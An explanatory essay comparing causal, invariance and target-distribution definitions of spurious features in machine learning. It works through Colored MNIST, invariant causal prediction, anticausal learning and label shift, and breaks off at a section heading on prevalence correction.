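# When causal, invariance and target-distribution definitions of a spurious feature disagree

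## What does it mean to call a predictive feature spurious?

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but that a system should not rely on. Some writers say this is because the feature does not cause the answer, others because its link with the answer changes from one place or time to the next, and others because it misleads in the particular setting where people will use the system. Many features have all three faults, so few people notice the difference. But when a feature has only one or two of these faults, two people can agree on all the facts about it and still disagree about whether it is spurious.

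### Cows, camels and some vocabulary

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the usual example as a thought experiment about a program that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a program that learns from them can keep its errors low by labelling green images as cows and beige images as camels. This rule fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a sandy beach.

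The label, Y, is the correct answer, here "cow" or "camel". A feature (or cue), X, is any property of the input that the program could use to predict the label, such as the colour of the ground or the outline of the animal's back. A feature and a label are correlated if they tend to vary together, for whatever reason. The program learns from training data, a collection of labelled examples. Its developers then measure how often it is right on test data, examples they kept back.

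Developers commonly make the two collections by shuffling one pile and splitting it. Both then have the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases, so cows on grass are equally common in each. This becomes a problem when the pile comes from several environments, which are settings in which someone collects data, such as countries, hospitals or years, each with its own distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in the first and 90% in the second. If each country also supplies as many camels as cows, with green ground behind 20% of the camels in the first and 10% in the second, the rule "green means cow" is right 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. It scores 85% on a shuffled test that draws equally on both. In a third country, where 30% of the cows and 70% of the camels stand on green, the rule is right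 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

This kind of change between the distribution a system learned from and the one it meets later is called a distribution shift. Cases from the first two countries are in-distribution for this program, and cases from the third are out-of-distribution. The 85% score does not indicate the drop, because shuffling discarded the record of which country each picture came from. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same criticism of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would have a similar mix.

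The story has a basis in real photographs, though not of camels. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed three pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow on pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another by the sea it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures prove little, but the paper's main experiment used many more images, from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement) at 20 places in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from ten of the places. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animal images taken at the same places on other days, and 41.04% of those from nine new places. The mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably does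 not explain the gap.

The background may have been partly to blame. When the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones, so the rate at new places was still more than double. Lighting, viewpoint and type of camera also vary from place to place, and cropping removes none of these differences. The experiment therefore establishes that something about the location misled the classifier, but not that it was the scenery. Researchers still use these images to study distribution shift. For instance, *WildIng* (2026) tests whether a wildlife recogniser carries over between regions with different species and landscapes.

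Another term, "shortcut", comes from work on benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare their systems. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark by using a cue that the benchmark's makers did not intend to reward. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, illustrate the idea with Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early 20th century. Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was following involuntary cues in the trainer's body language. His answers were good as long as someone who knew the sum stood in view.

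### How to read a causal graph

The first of the three reasons for distrusting a feature concerns causes, which can be drawn as a graph. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) informally define X as a cause of Y if Y relies on X in any way for its value. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graph represents its author's assumptions about the world. Pearl and colleagues stress that no statistical method can determine the causal story from the data alone.

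Three causal structures are enough for most of what follows. In the first, X → Y, the feature X causes the label Y, as smoking causes lung cancer. Changing X changes Y, or at least makes Y more or less likely.

In the second, Y → X, the feature is an effect of the label and is called anticausal. For example, if the label is whether a patient has flu, a high temperature is an anticausal feature. Patients with a high temperature are much more likely to have flu, but a pill that lowers their temperature does not cure the flu.

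The third shape is X ← Z → Y, where another variable, Z, influences both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two are therefore correlated, but changing the tides would not change the brightness. If the data contain no record of Z, it is a hidden confounder. A common cause can even reverse a relationship. Pearl and colleagues describe a study in which people who exercise more have lower cholesterol within every age group but higher cholesterol across all ages together. Age is the common cause, because older people in the example both exercise more and have higher cholesterol.

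A proxy is a feature that carries information about the label without causing it. Body temperature is a proxy for flu, and the brightness of the night is a proxy for the tide. Grass is a proxy for cows because cattle need pasture, farmers put them there, and photographers find them there. Which of these reasons matters most is debatable, but none of them involves the grass determining the animal's species.

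### From "not a cause" to "does not hold elsewhere"

Statisticians used the word "spurious" long before image classifiers existed. Aldrich (1995), in *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, credits Karl Pearson and Udny Yule with the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians have used since. In 1897, Pearson used "spurious" for the correlation that appears when two measurements are each divided by a third, even though all three are unrelated. In another passage, reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, he writes that a mixture of several groups will show a correlation even if no group does by itself, and that this correlation "may properly be called spurious".

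Yule meant something else in 1926 when he wrote about "nonsense-correlations" between time series. These were flukes that would fade if one could watch the two series for much longer. Moneda (2021), in *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, a blog post on the history of the term, points out that this fits badly with the common-cause case, because a common cause may keep two things correlated for as long as it operates. The moon, for example, will go on linking bright nights to large tides. Statisticians' own usage therefore already contained the beginnings of the later disagreement.

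The causal reading prevailed in statistics. Simon (1954) made it precise in *Spurious Correlation*. To test whether a correlation between two variables is genuine, one has to place them in a wider system, with further variables and equations, and make enough assumptions to identify that system's parameters. The correlation is genuine if a causal relation links the two variables in the wider system. The verdict therefore depends on the assumptions as well as on the data. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, a public lecture from 1996, gives everyday examples. A rooster's crow regularly accompanies the sunrise, and a barometer reading accompanies rain, but the crow doesn't cause the sunrise and the reading doesn't cause the rain. Pearl argues that probability theory can express that mud and rain occur together but not that mud does not cause rain, because it has no term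 for "cause". For much of the 20th century, the one accepted way to find out whether X causes Y was Ronald Fisher's randomised experiment, in which the experimenter sets X at random and observes Y.

Machine learning researchers use a different test for spuriousness than statisticians do. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it can't be relied on to continue as before. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Clever Hans survey, begin with the statisticians' sense, but they call backgrounds and textures spurious because such features tend to change when real-world data shift.

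The move to invariance had a practical motive. As Bell and Wang explain, most models learn from a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody can go back and randomize a variable. It is much easier to compare two datasets and check whether a correlation holds in both. Arjovsky and colleagues were still interested in causation, and treated stability across environments as a measurable sign of it, reasoning that what makes an animal a cow is the same in every country. The reliability of that sign is a separate question, and their definition of "spurious" can be applied without any view about causes.

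### What 287 papers mean by the word

Bell and Wang studied what machine learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. One of their examples is a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, which Zech and colleagues examined in 2018. The system had learned to use a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The token's position varied slightly between hospitals and helped to predict how common the disease was. One could object that the token has nothing to do with the task, that the system will fail at a fourth hospital, that no physician would diagnose that way, or that a patient may come to harm. Bell and Wang call these four objections pragmatic frames.

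To see how often each one occurs, they searched Semantic Scholar, a large database of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut". They found 713 papers with at least one citation and a freely available text, and drew 200 at random. Many were off the subject (a "shortcut connection" is a part of a neural network), which left 49. They added 16 more from the bibliographies, for a first sample of 65. Both authors coded these independently, then agreed on a shared list of frames. They screened the remaining 513 papers with the help of a research assistant, and coded another 222 with the same list, for a total of 287.

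| Why the correlation is objectionable | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability: it does not hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance: it has no bearing on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness: using it does social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness: a person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition: it is not a causal link | 12 | 4% |

The rows add up to 375 because a paper can count under several frames. For example, Bell and Wang quote a 2020 paper by Nagarajan and colleagues for the points that some correlations hold only in training and that relying on them can produce unfair results for minority groups.

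The counts record only the reasons that researchers published. Many papers define the term loosely, so the coders had to infer a frame from the stated motivation for the method. The list of frames came from the first 65 papers. Bell and Wang looked for new frames in the second round and found none, but readers who already have a list tend to find what is on it. I would not make much of the difference between 36% and 28%, but no plausible recoding would close the gap between 126 papers and 12. A reader from statistics who takes "spurious" in a machine-learning paper to mean "not causal" will usually be supplying a definition that the paper does not use.

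### Three definitions and one score

"Does not generalize" is still too vague to determine whether a feature is spurious. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify where a correlation should hold, and no correlation holds everywhere. One natural way to be more specific is to choose a set of environments and ask whether the correlation is the same in all of them. Another is to choose the one setting that matters and ask whether the feature helps prediction there. Together with the statisticians' sense, these give three definitions.

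- On the causal definition, a feature is spurious if changing it, with all else left alone, would not change the label.
- On the invariance definition, a feature is spurious if its relation to the label differs between environments in a stated set.
- On the target-distribution definition, a feature is spurious for a given use if relying on it, as learned in training, lowers performance there.

The target distribution is the mix of cases that the system will meet in that use. None of the three definitions covers every case in the table. Bell and Wang mention that online abuse falls heavily on minority groups, so a filter that treats any mention of such a group as a sign of abuse is using a stable correlation, but it still penalizes innocent messages. Objections to features like this one need an argument about harm.

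The choice of definition matters to anyone who has to interpret a benchmark score. Three people might read the 85% score of the program that looks at the ground. The first runs a photo archive and wants to sort more pictures from the same two countries. For that purpose 85% is an accurate forecast and the grass is useful, so it is not spurious on the target-distribution definition. The second wants to sell the program in many countries, and needs to know that the link between grass and cows is 80% in one place and 90% in another, and might be anything in a third. The third wants to report that the program can recognise a cow. That claim would be doubtful even if every cow stood on grass, because the program would give the same answer if someone removed the cow from the picture.

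## How does each definition decide, and when do all three agree?

The three people reading the 85% score would each need different evidence to decide whether the grass is a spurious feature. A small artificial dataset is enough to work through all three cases, because its makers chose every number in it.

### Red and green digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built the Colored MNIST dataset from the MNIST digits. The task is to predict 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The researchers gave each image the label that fits its digit and then reversed a random 25% of the labels, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green, with red standing for label 1 and green for label 0. The colour disagrees with the final label in 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

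Suppose the two training environments are the same size and half the images in each have label 1. A rule that predicts from colour is then right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A rule that predicts from shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. A program with access to both cues does best in training by using only colour, because colour is right 65% of the time when the two disagree.

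A neural network trained in the ordinary way came close to this, scoring 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. No rule can exceed 85% on fresh images from the training environments, so the network had probably memorised some of its training images. The same kind of network, trained on greyscale copies, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

### The causal definition as a formula

On the causal definition, X is spurious if

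P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x.

Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, regardless of what would naturally have determined it. The distribution of Y under this intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)), can differ from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be x.

We cannot learn the causal structure from data alone, but we know it for Colored MNIST. Among the red training images, 85% have label 1. If every image were repainted red, 50% would have label 1, and the same is true for green, so colour is spurious. If every digit were replaced with a 7 before the labels are assigned, 75% of the images would get label 1, compared with 25% if every digit were replaced with a 2, so shape is not spurious.

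Writers who use a causal definition may still differ about which causes count. The formula above counts every cause of the label, however indirect. A stricter version changes X while holding every other recorded feature fixed, which leaves only the direct causes. If smoking caused lung cancer only through tar in the lungs, and tar was a recorded feature, smoking would be a cause on the looser version but not on the stricter one. A third version, counterfactual invariance, applies to single cases. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as the requirement that a system's score stay the same whenever two inputs differ only in spurious features.

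Effects of the label are harder to classify. The formula makes all of them spurious, including a flu patient's high temperature. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one student has heard the machine learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf argue that even recognising MNIST digits is anticausal, because the writer first had a digit in mind and the ink is the effect. The other student replies that the image causes the label, because a human annotator wrote the label down after looking at the image. On Schölkopf's reading, the formula would make the shape of a 7 a spurious sign that it is a 7. Hardly anyone would accept this, so a person who reads the labels his way and wants a causal definition has to exempt at least some effects of the label. The issue does not arise in Colored MNIST, because the researchers derived the labels from the digits.

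### The invariance definition as a formula

Let E be the stated set of environments, and let Pᵉ be the probability in environment e. On the invariance definition, X is spurious relative to E if there are two environments e and f in E, and some value x, for which

Pᵉ(Y | X = x) ≠ Pᶠ(Y | X = x).

In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, a red image has label 1 with probability 80% and 90% respectively, so colour is spurious. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75% in both, so shape is not spurious. Invariant risk minimization, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, looks for features on which the same rule is best in every training environment. The ten-point difference for colour was enough for the method to work without being told which cue to ignore, and it scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

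Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on E. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would not have been spurious relative to them, whatever happened in the test environment. With a single environment, or one dataset split at random, there are no distinct environments to compare, so no feature can be spurious.

The data also can't be divided into environments arbitrarily. If someone pools the training images and treats the red ones as one environment and the green ones as another, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 94% in the red environment and 35% in the green. The relationship between shape and label now appears highly unstable, although the digits and labels haven't changed. This happens because colour is an effect of the label, so sorting by colour partly sorts by label. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen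 (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, show that one can safely divide the data by a variable that is not an effect of the label, such as one whose value was fixed before the label's.

The verdict also depends on which other features are considered. Shape alone has the same relation to the label in both training environments. But for red images of digits from 5 to 9, the probability of label 1 is 92% in one environment and 96% in the other. Shape and colour together are unstable because colour is. It is therefore more precise to call a set of features stable or unstable than a single feature.

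### The target-distribution definition as a formula

Let Z stand for all the other features that the system can use. Let f be the rule with the highest accuracy in training among rules that use both X and Z, and let g be the best in training among rules that use Z alone. On the target-distribution definition, X is spurious for a target T if

accuracy of f in T < accuracy of g in T.

When the test environment is the target, f, which follows colour, scores 10% and g, which follows shape, scores 75%, so colour is spurious for this target. If colour agreed with the label in a share t of the target's images, f would score t and g would still score 75%, so colour would be spurious for targets with t below 75% and useful for those above it. The calculation requires labelled cases from the target, or a good guess about them, but no causal graph or list of environments.

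The verdict on a feature depends on what the system would use in its place. In greyscale images, a rule that cannot use shape can only guess, and gets 50%. In the coloured images, removing shape changes nothing, because the best rule on the training data follows colour anyway. Results from the two networks of Arjovsky and colleagues lead to the same verdict on colour as the calculation, with 17.1% accuracy when colour is available and 73.0% when it is not. But real networks do not always find the best rule, so a small difference between two of them might come from the training and not from the feature.

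A target-distribution definition can also use the same target for everyone. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, compare the training data with an "ideal" distribution in which every combination of label and potentially misleading factor is equally common. In an ideal Colored MNIST, half the images with each label would be red. Colour would predict the label with 50% accuracy and shape with 75%, so colour would be spurious for every user. That includes a user whose own images had colours that agreed with the label 95% of the time, who would lose 20 percentage points of accuracy by using shape instead.

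### From stable relations to causes

The causal and invariance definitions are linked because the probability of Y given all its direct causes stays the same however those causes got their values, as long as nobody interferes with the process that produces Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. In Colored MNIST, for example, a seven gets label 1 with probability 75% whether an environment contains mostly sevens or mostly twos.

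Peters and colleagues turned this around and used stability to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. List every subset of the recorded features, including the empty subset.
2. Test, for each subset, whether its relation to Y is the same in all the environments.
3. Report only those features that belong to every subset that passed.

The last step is needed because several subsets may pass, and there may be no way to tell which one is the set of direct causes. That set should be among them, though, so any feature they all share must be a direct cause.

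Suppose someone records shape and colour as two variables and applies these steps to the two training environments, with enough data for reliable tests. Colour alone fails, and so do shape and colour together. Shape alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because half the labels are 1 in both environments. No feature belongs to the empty subset, so the method reports nothing. If 70% of the digits in the second environment were from 5 to 9, 60% of the images there would have label 1, and the empty subset would fail. Only shape alone would then pass, and the method would correctly report shape.

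Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the method reports one or more features that are not causes at most 5% of the time. The guarantee does not cover features the method leaves out. These may still be causes, as shape was in the first calculation, so an empty report is not evidence that any feature is spurious.

In practice the method finds few causal links. Bühlmann describes a study of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one environment and 1,479 strains, each missing a single gene, as the other. The researchers took each gene in turn as Y and looked for its causes among the rest. At the 5% level, corrected for the number of searches, they found eight causal links, six of which were strong effects when checked against gene deletions.

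### The worst-case guarantee and its conditions

The connection to the target-distribution definition is a theorem about the worst target that might come up. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every possible target, but colour can be related to them in any way. A rule that follows shape then scores 75% in every target. No other rule, such as one that follows shape only in green images, can guarantee more, because in one possible target colour is unrelated to both label and shape, and no rule can exceed 75% there. The rule based on the cause, shape, therefore has the highest possible worst-case accuracy.

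Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a general version for predicting quantities. If the relation between Y and some set of features is the same in every possible target, and anything else may vary, then predicting from that set gives the smallest worst-case error. Bühlmann states the causal form of the result for linear models, in which the rule with the smallest worst-case squared error has the causal effects as its coefficients. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem takes a stable set as given, but there may be several to choose from. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that the full set of stable features is not always the best choice in the worst case, and gives a condition on the causal graph under which it is.

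The guarantee for causes has three conditions.

**All the causes are recorded.** Suppose that the thickness of the pen stroke also mattered, and that shape agreed with the label 90% of the time for thin strokes and 60% for thick ones. If each environment had as many thin strokes as thick ones, shape would agree with the label 75% of the time in all of them. In a target with only thick strokes, agreement would fall to 60%, and someone who had not recorded thickness would have had no warning. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, prove that a set with only some of the causes can be stable in every observed environment and still fail when the missing causes shift. They therefore distinguish features that are stable across the observed environments from features that are stable across all the environments that the same causal process could generate.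 A hidden confounder creates a similar problem. Bühlmann reports that invariant causal prediction can then still find variables upstream of the label, but they need not be direct causes.

**The process that generates the label stays the same.** Peters and colleagues allow almost any intervention on the features but none on Y. Arjovsky and colleagues also let the amount of noise in Y vary, as long as the average of Y given its causes stays the same. Their dataset would violate even this weaker condition if the proportion of reversed labels differed between environments. Bühlmann points out that invariant causal prediction fails safely when the environments act directly on Y, because with enough data no subset of features passes its invariance test and the method reports no causes.

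**The other features may shift without limit.** If colour were known to agree with the label at least 78% of the time in any target, a rule that followed colour would guarantee 78% accuracy, and the causal rule would be second best. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) study a setting where a hidden confounder affects both the features and Y. They show that the causal rule has the smallest worst-case error if at least one possible target cuts the link between the confounder and the features. For linear rules, it is also enough that the features can shift without limit in every direction. If the shifts are limited and leave the confounding in place, a non-causal rule may do better.

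Christiansen and colleagues prove that such a rule can do worse than the causal rule if the actual shifts go beyond those it was designed for, just as a rule that followed colour would do worse than one that followed shape if the agreement fell to 60%. Bühlmann discusses a compromise called anchor regression, in which the user chooses the size of the shifts to guard against and the method finds the linear rule with the smallest worst-case error for shifts up to that size.

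Arjovsky and colleagues consider a cause X₁, an outcome Y equal to X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ equal to Y plus noise with a variance of 1. If X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10, the best linear prediction of Y is 0.09 times X₁ plus 0.91 times X₂, because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. If something then sets X₂ to a million, the rule predicts about 909,000 for an outcome that is typically between −9 and 9. If X₂ can be set to any value, the worst-case error is bounded only for a rule that gives X₂ no weight.

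The three definitions must agree if the features include all the direct causes of the label, the stated set of environments contains every possible change to the features but none to the label's own mechanism, and the target is the worst of those environments. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that, across such a set, a rule is stable exactly when it uses only the direct causes, and that exactly these rules have the smallest worst-case error. The definitions can disagree if any of the conditions fails. If the features omit a cause or the label's mechanism changes, a cause can be unstable. If the set of environments is small, a feature that is not a cause can be stable. If the target is milder than the worst case, an unstable feature can be useful.

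The definitions can also agree when the conditions do not hold. In the original Colored MNIST, the stated set contains only two environments, but colour is spurious under all three definitions.

### Eight patterns

Changing the percentages in Colored MNIST produces every possible combination of verdicts. The table uses the two training environments as the stated set. In the rows about colour, shape is also available and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. In the rows about shape, the images are greyscale, so a system that cannot use shape has to guess. The proportion of labels that the researchers reverse varies in these rows.

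| Feature | Agrees with label in training | Agrees with label in target | Accuracy in target with feature / without | Causal | Invariance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80%, 90% | 10% | 10% / 75% | spurious | spurious | spurious |
| Colour | 80%, 90% | 80% | 80% / 75% | spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Colour | 85%, 85% | 10% | 10% / 75% | spurious | not spurious | spurious |
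| Colour | 85%, 85% | 85% | 85% / 75% | spurious | not spurious | not spurious |
| Shape | 70%, 80% | 25% | 25% / 50% | not spurious | spurious | spurious |
| Shape | 70%, 80% | 75% | 75% / 50% | not spurious | spurious | not spurious |
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 25% | 25% / 50% | not spurious | not spurious | spurious |
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 75% | 75% / 50% | not spurious | not spurious | not spurious |

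Shape is a cause in all four of its rows, because replacing the digit would always change the probability of the label. Where shape agrees with the label only 25% of the time, the researchers have reversed three quarters of the labels, so the digit still affects the label, but in the opposite direction. Reversing the labels this way breaks the condition about the label's own mechanism and is a case of concept shift, a change between environments in the probability of the label given the features.

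Colour is never a cause, but it is stable in two of its rows, just as a bright night is a stable sign of a large tide without causing it. Stability therefore does not show that a feature is a cause, although some presentations of the subject infer this. In the lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, Cho (2024) offers, as an alternative to a full causal graph, the convention that a correlation is causal if it holds in both training and test, and spurious if not. This is harmless as a convention, but it makes colour a cause whenever its agreement with the label stays at 85%, even though repainting an image would not change its label. Fokoué's proof that systems which rely on spurious features fail elsewhere includes the step that a feature with an unchanged relation to the label would be "invariant and hence causal". That step is valid only if the environments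 are varied enough to expose every feature that is not a cause.

Peters and colleagues are more careful, deliberately keeping the word "causality" out of their assumption about stability and noting that several sets of features can satisfy it. Colour also need not be the unstable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments on versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and the digit is not.

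### Why a stable feature can mislead only somewhere new

In two rows of the table, a feature is stable across the stated environments but lowers accuracy in the target, which differs from all of those environments. If the target were one of them, and the probability of the label given X and Z together were the same in every environment, removing X could not raise accuracy. For each combination of X and Z, a well-fitted rule picks the label that was most common in training. That label would also be the most common one for that combination in the target, so no other rule based on X and Z, including one that uses Z alone, could do better there.

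The argument would fail if only X's own relation to the label were stable. Suppose that shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each of two training environments, while colour agrees 90% of the time in the first and 56% in the second. Colour agrees 73% of the time over both environments, so the best training rule follows shape, but without shape it would follow colour. Using shape therefore lowers accuracy in the first environment from 90% to 75%. Shape is spurious for this target even though it is a cause, its own relation to the label is stable, and the target is one of the environments that were checked. An evaluator relying on the argument has to check the stability of all the features that the system uses, taken together.

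The rule also has to be well fitted for every combination in the target. If the training data contained no green images of a 7, they would not determine what a system should do with one. Zhou and colleagues consider the case where the probability of the label given the input is the same in training as in their ideal distribution. They prove that if the training data also contain every input in the ideal distribution, the features that keep all the useful information in training, and as little else as possible, are also the right ones for the ideal distribution. If some inputs are missing, the features learned in training may include spurious ones, even though that probability is the same.

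An evaluator who has labelled data from the target can fix this by adding the target to the stated set. A colour that agrees with the label 85%, 85% and 10% of the time is no longer stable, so it moves from the row for stable but harmful features to the row for features that are spurious on all three definitions. A shape that agrees 75%, 75% and 25% of the time is no longer stable either, but it is still a cause, so the causal definition does not count it as spurious. Adding the target leaves six of the eight patterns.

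Without labelled data from the target, the evaluator can only assume that the stability will continue. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues emphasise that nobody can test this assumption on the training data, and they doubt that one can say anything useful about an unseen target without some such assumption. Cho gives the extreme case, a target in which the probability of each label given the input is exactly reversed. The better a system learns the training data, the worse it does on this target, and it can avoid this only by not learning at all.

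## Can a feature that does not cause the label be reliable evidence?

Some non-causal relations have held wherever anyone has checked, though nobody can prove in advance that they will last. On most coasts, the difference between high and low water is greatest around full moon and new moon. A device that measured only the brightness of the sky on clear nights could learn to predict the size of the tide. Bell and Wang call this correlation spurious on causal grounds, but they expect a model using it to do reasonably well. Brightness is not spurious under the invariance definition, because its relation to the tide is much the same across coasts with clear skies. It is not spurious under the target-distribution definition either, because a forecaster with no other information would do worse without it.

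Symptoms may also be reliable evidence of an illness, though they do not cause it. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note that a system restricted to causes would ignore symptoms when predicting an illness, although their relation to it may hold in every environment in a study. They were responding to comparisons on real data in which adding effects of the label as features raised accuracy in new environments.

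### Predicting effects and predicting causes

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two tasks. Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its cause, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from their smoking. Anticausal prediction means inferring a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers flu from a high temperature.

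Their argument assumes, much as invariant causal prediction does, that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. P(effect | cause) then stays the same when the frequency of the cause changes. In causal prediction, where X causes Y, this stable quantity is P(Y | X), which is what a system learns to estimate. In anticausal prediction, where Y causes X, it is P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) changes whenever the label becomes more or less common.

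The assumption also implies that unlabelled data should help in anticausal prediction but not in causal prediction, which researchers can test. Suppose a clinic has a thousand extra temperature readings without diagnoses. If flu raises temperature, the readings should form two overlapping clumps, and the dip between them helps to show where to draw the line between sick and healthy. A thousand extra records of how much people smoke, without diagnoses, would not help to show how smoking affects the lungs.

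Schölkopf and colleagues checked this by re-analysing results from earlier studies. One study covered 31 datasets in which the task was to predict a quantity. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets they judged anticausal, and usually made little difference in the nine they judged causal. This fits the hypothesis, but both groups are small and the researchers had to sort the datasets by their own judgement.

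### The pixels that show the cow

Recognising an object in a picture can be causal or anticausal prediction, depending on where the label comes from. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (2020) extends the anticausal reading of handwritten digits to photographs, since a cow causes the pixels in its photograph and not the reverse. A footnote treats labelling by an annotator as a separate process, in which the image causes the label. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) lists a third possibility, in which hidden variables influence both the image and the label. Unlabelled images often improve image classifiers, which counts against a purely causal reading but does not distinguish between the other two.

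Under the causal definition, whether the outline of a cow is spurious therefore depends on what the label records, as it does for the shape of a 7. If the label records which animal stood in front of the camera, editing the image cannot change it, so the outline and the grass are both spurious. If the label records what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, only the grass is spurious.

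The result is even stranger when the features are objects in the scene. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) say that one kind of object causes the presence of another if removing the first would tend to make the second disappear. In this sense, a car causes the presence of its wheels, and asphalt causes the presence of the car. Someone who accepted only causes as evidence for a car would have to ignore the wheels and look for asphalt.

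Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested whether this pattern is general. They trained a program on artificial data to guess which of two variables causes the other, and it guessed correctly for 79% of a standard set of 100 real pairs. They then applied it to the features that a neural network computes from photographs of 20 kinds of object. To see whether a feature responded to the object or to its surroundings, they blacked out one or the other and measured how much the feature changed. For all 20 kinds, the 1% of features that the program rated most clearly anticausal depended more on the object than the 1% it rated most clearly causal. When they compared the top 20% instead, this was true of 16 kinds.

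A program that is wrong about a fifth of known pairs may well have misjudged many individual features, but such errors would not produce the same difference 20 times out of 20. Much of the best evidence for an object is evidently an effect of the object. A causal definition can accept that evidence as non-spurious if the label is an annotator's judgement of the picture, but not if the label comes from somewhere else, such as a tissue sample taken after an X-ray. Editing the X-ray would not change the sample, so even the tumour's shadow is spurious under the causal definition.

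### One symptom at two prevalences

Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A hospital trains a system on patients, half of whom are sick, and then uses it to screen a population in which 1% are sick. The table shows what to expect among 10,000 people in each setting.

| | 50% sick | 1% sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people with the symptom | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
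| Healthy people with the symptom | 500 of 5,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Chance of disease, given the symptom | 90% | 8.3% |
| Chance of disease, given no symptom | 10% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the rule "symptom means sick" | 90% | 90% |

P(symptom | disease) is 90% in both settings, but P(disease | symptom) falls from 90% to about 8%. The symptom is therefore spurious under the invariance definition, which compares P(Y | X) between environments, even though P(X | Y) is stable. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the term label shift for a change in which P(X | Y) stays fixed and the frequency of the label varies. In a covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays fixed and the frequency of the inputs varies.

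Neither test is stricter than the other. Suppose that in two countries, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, but half the people smoke in the first country and a tenth smoke in the second. P(cancer | smoker) is the same in both, but 91% of cancer patients smoke in the first country and 53% in the second. Smoking, which is a cause, therefore fails the test that the symptom passed.

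Accuracy does not reflect the change in how strongly the symptom indicates sickness. The rule "symptom means sick" is right about 90% of people in both settings, but in the second, eleven out of twelve people it calls sick are healthy. Using accuracy also makes the target-distribution definition oddly sensitive to the training data. If exactly half the training patients are sick, a system that cannot use the symptom has to guess. It is right 50% of the time in the screened population, so the symptom is useful there. If 49% of the training patients are sick, the system without the symptom learns to call everyone healthy. It is then right 99% of the time, which is better than with the symptom, so the symptom is spurious for that target.

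No screening programme would prefer the second system, because it detects no one with the condition. Yet accuracy is one of the measures researchers use most often to compare medical image classifiers, according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023).

### Correcting for prevalence

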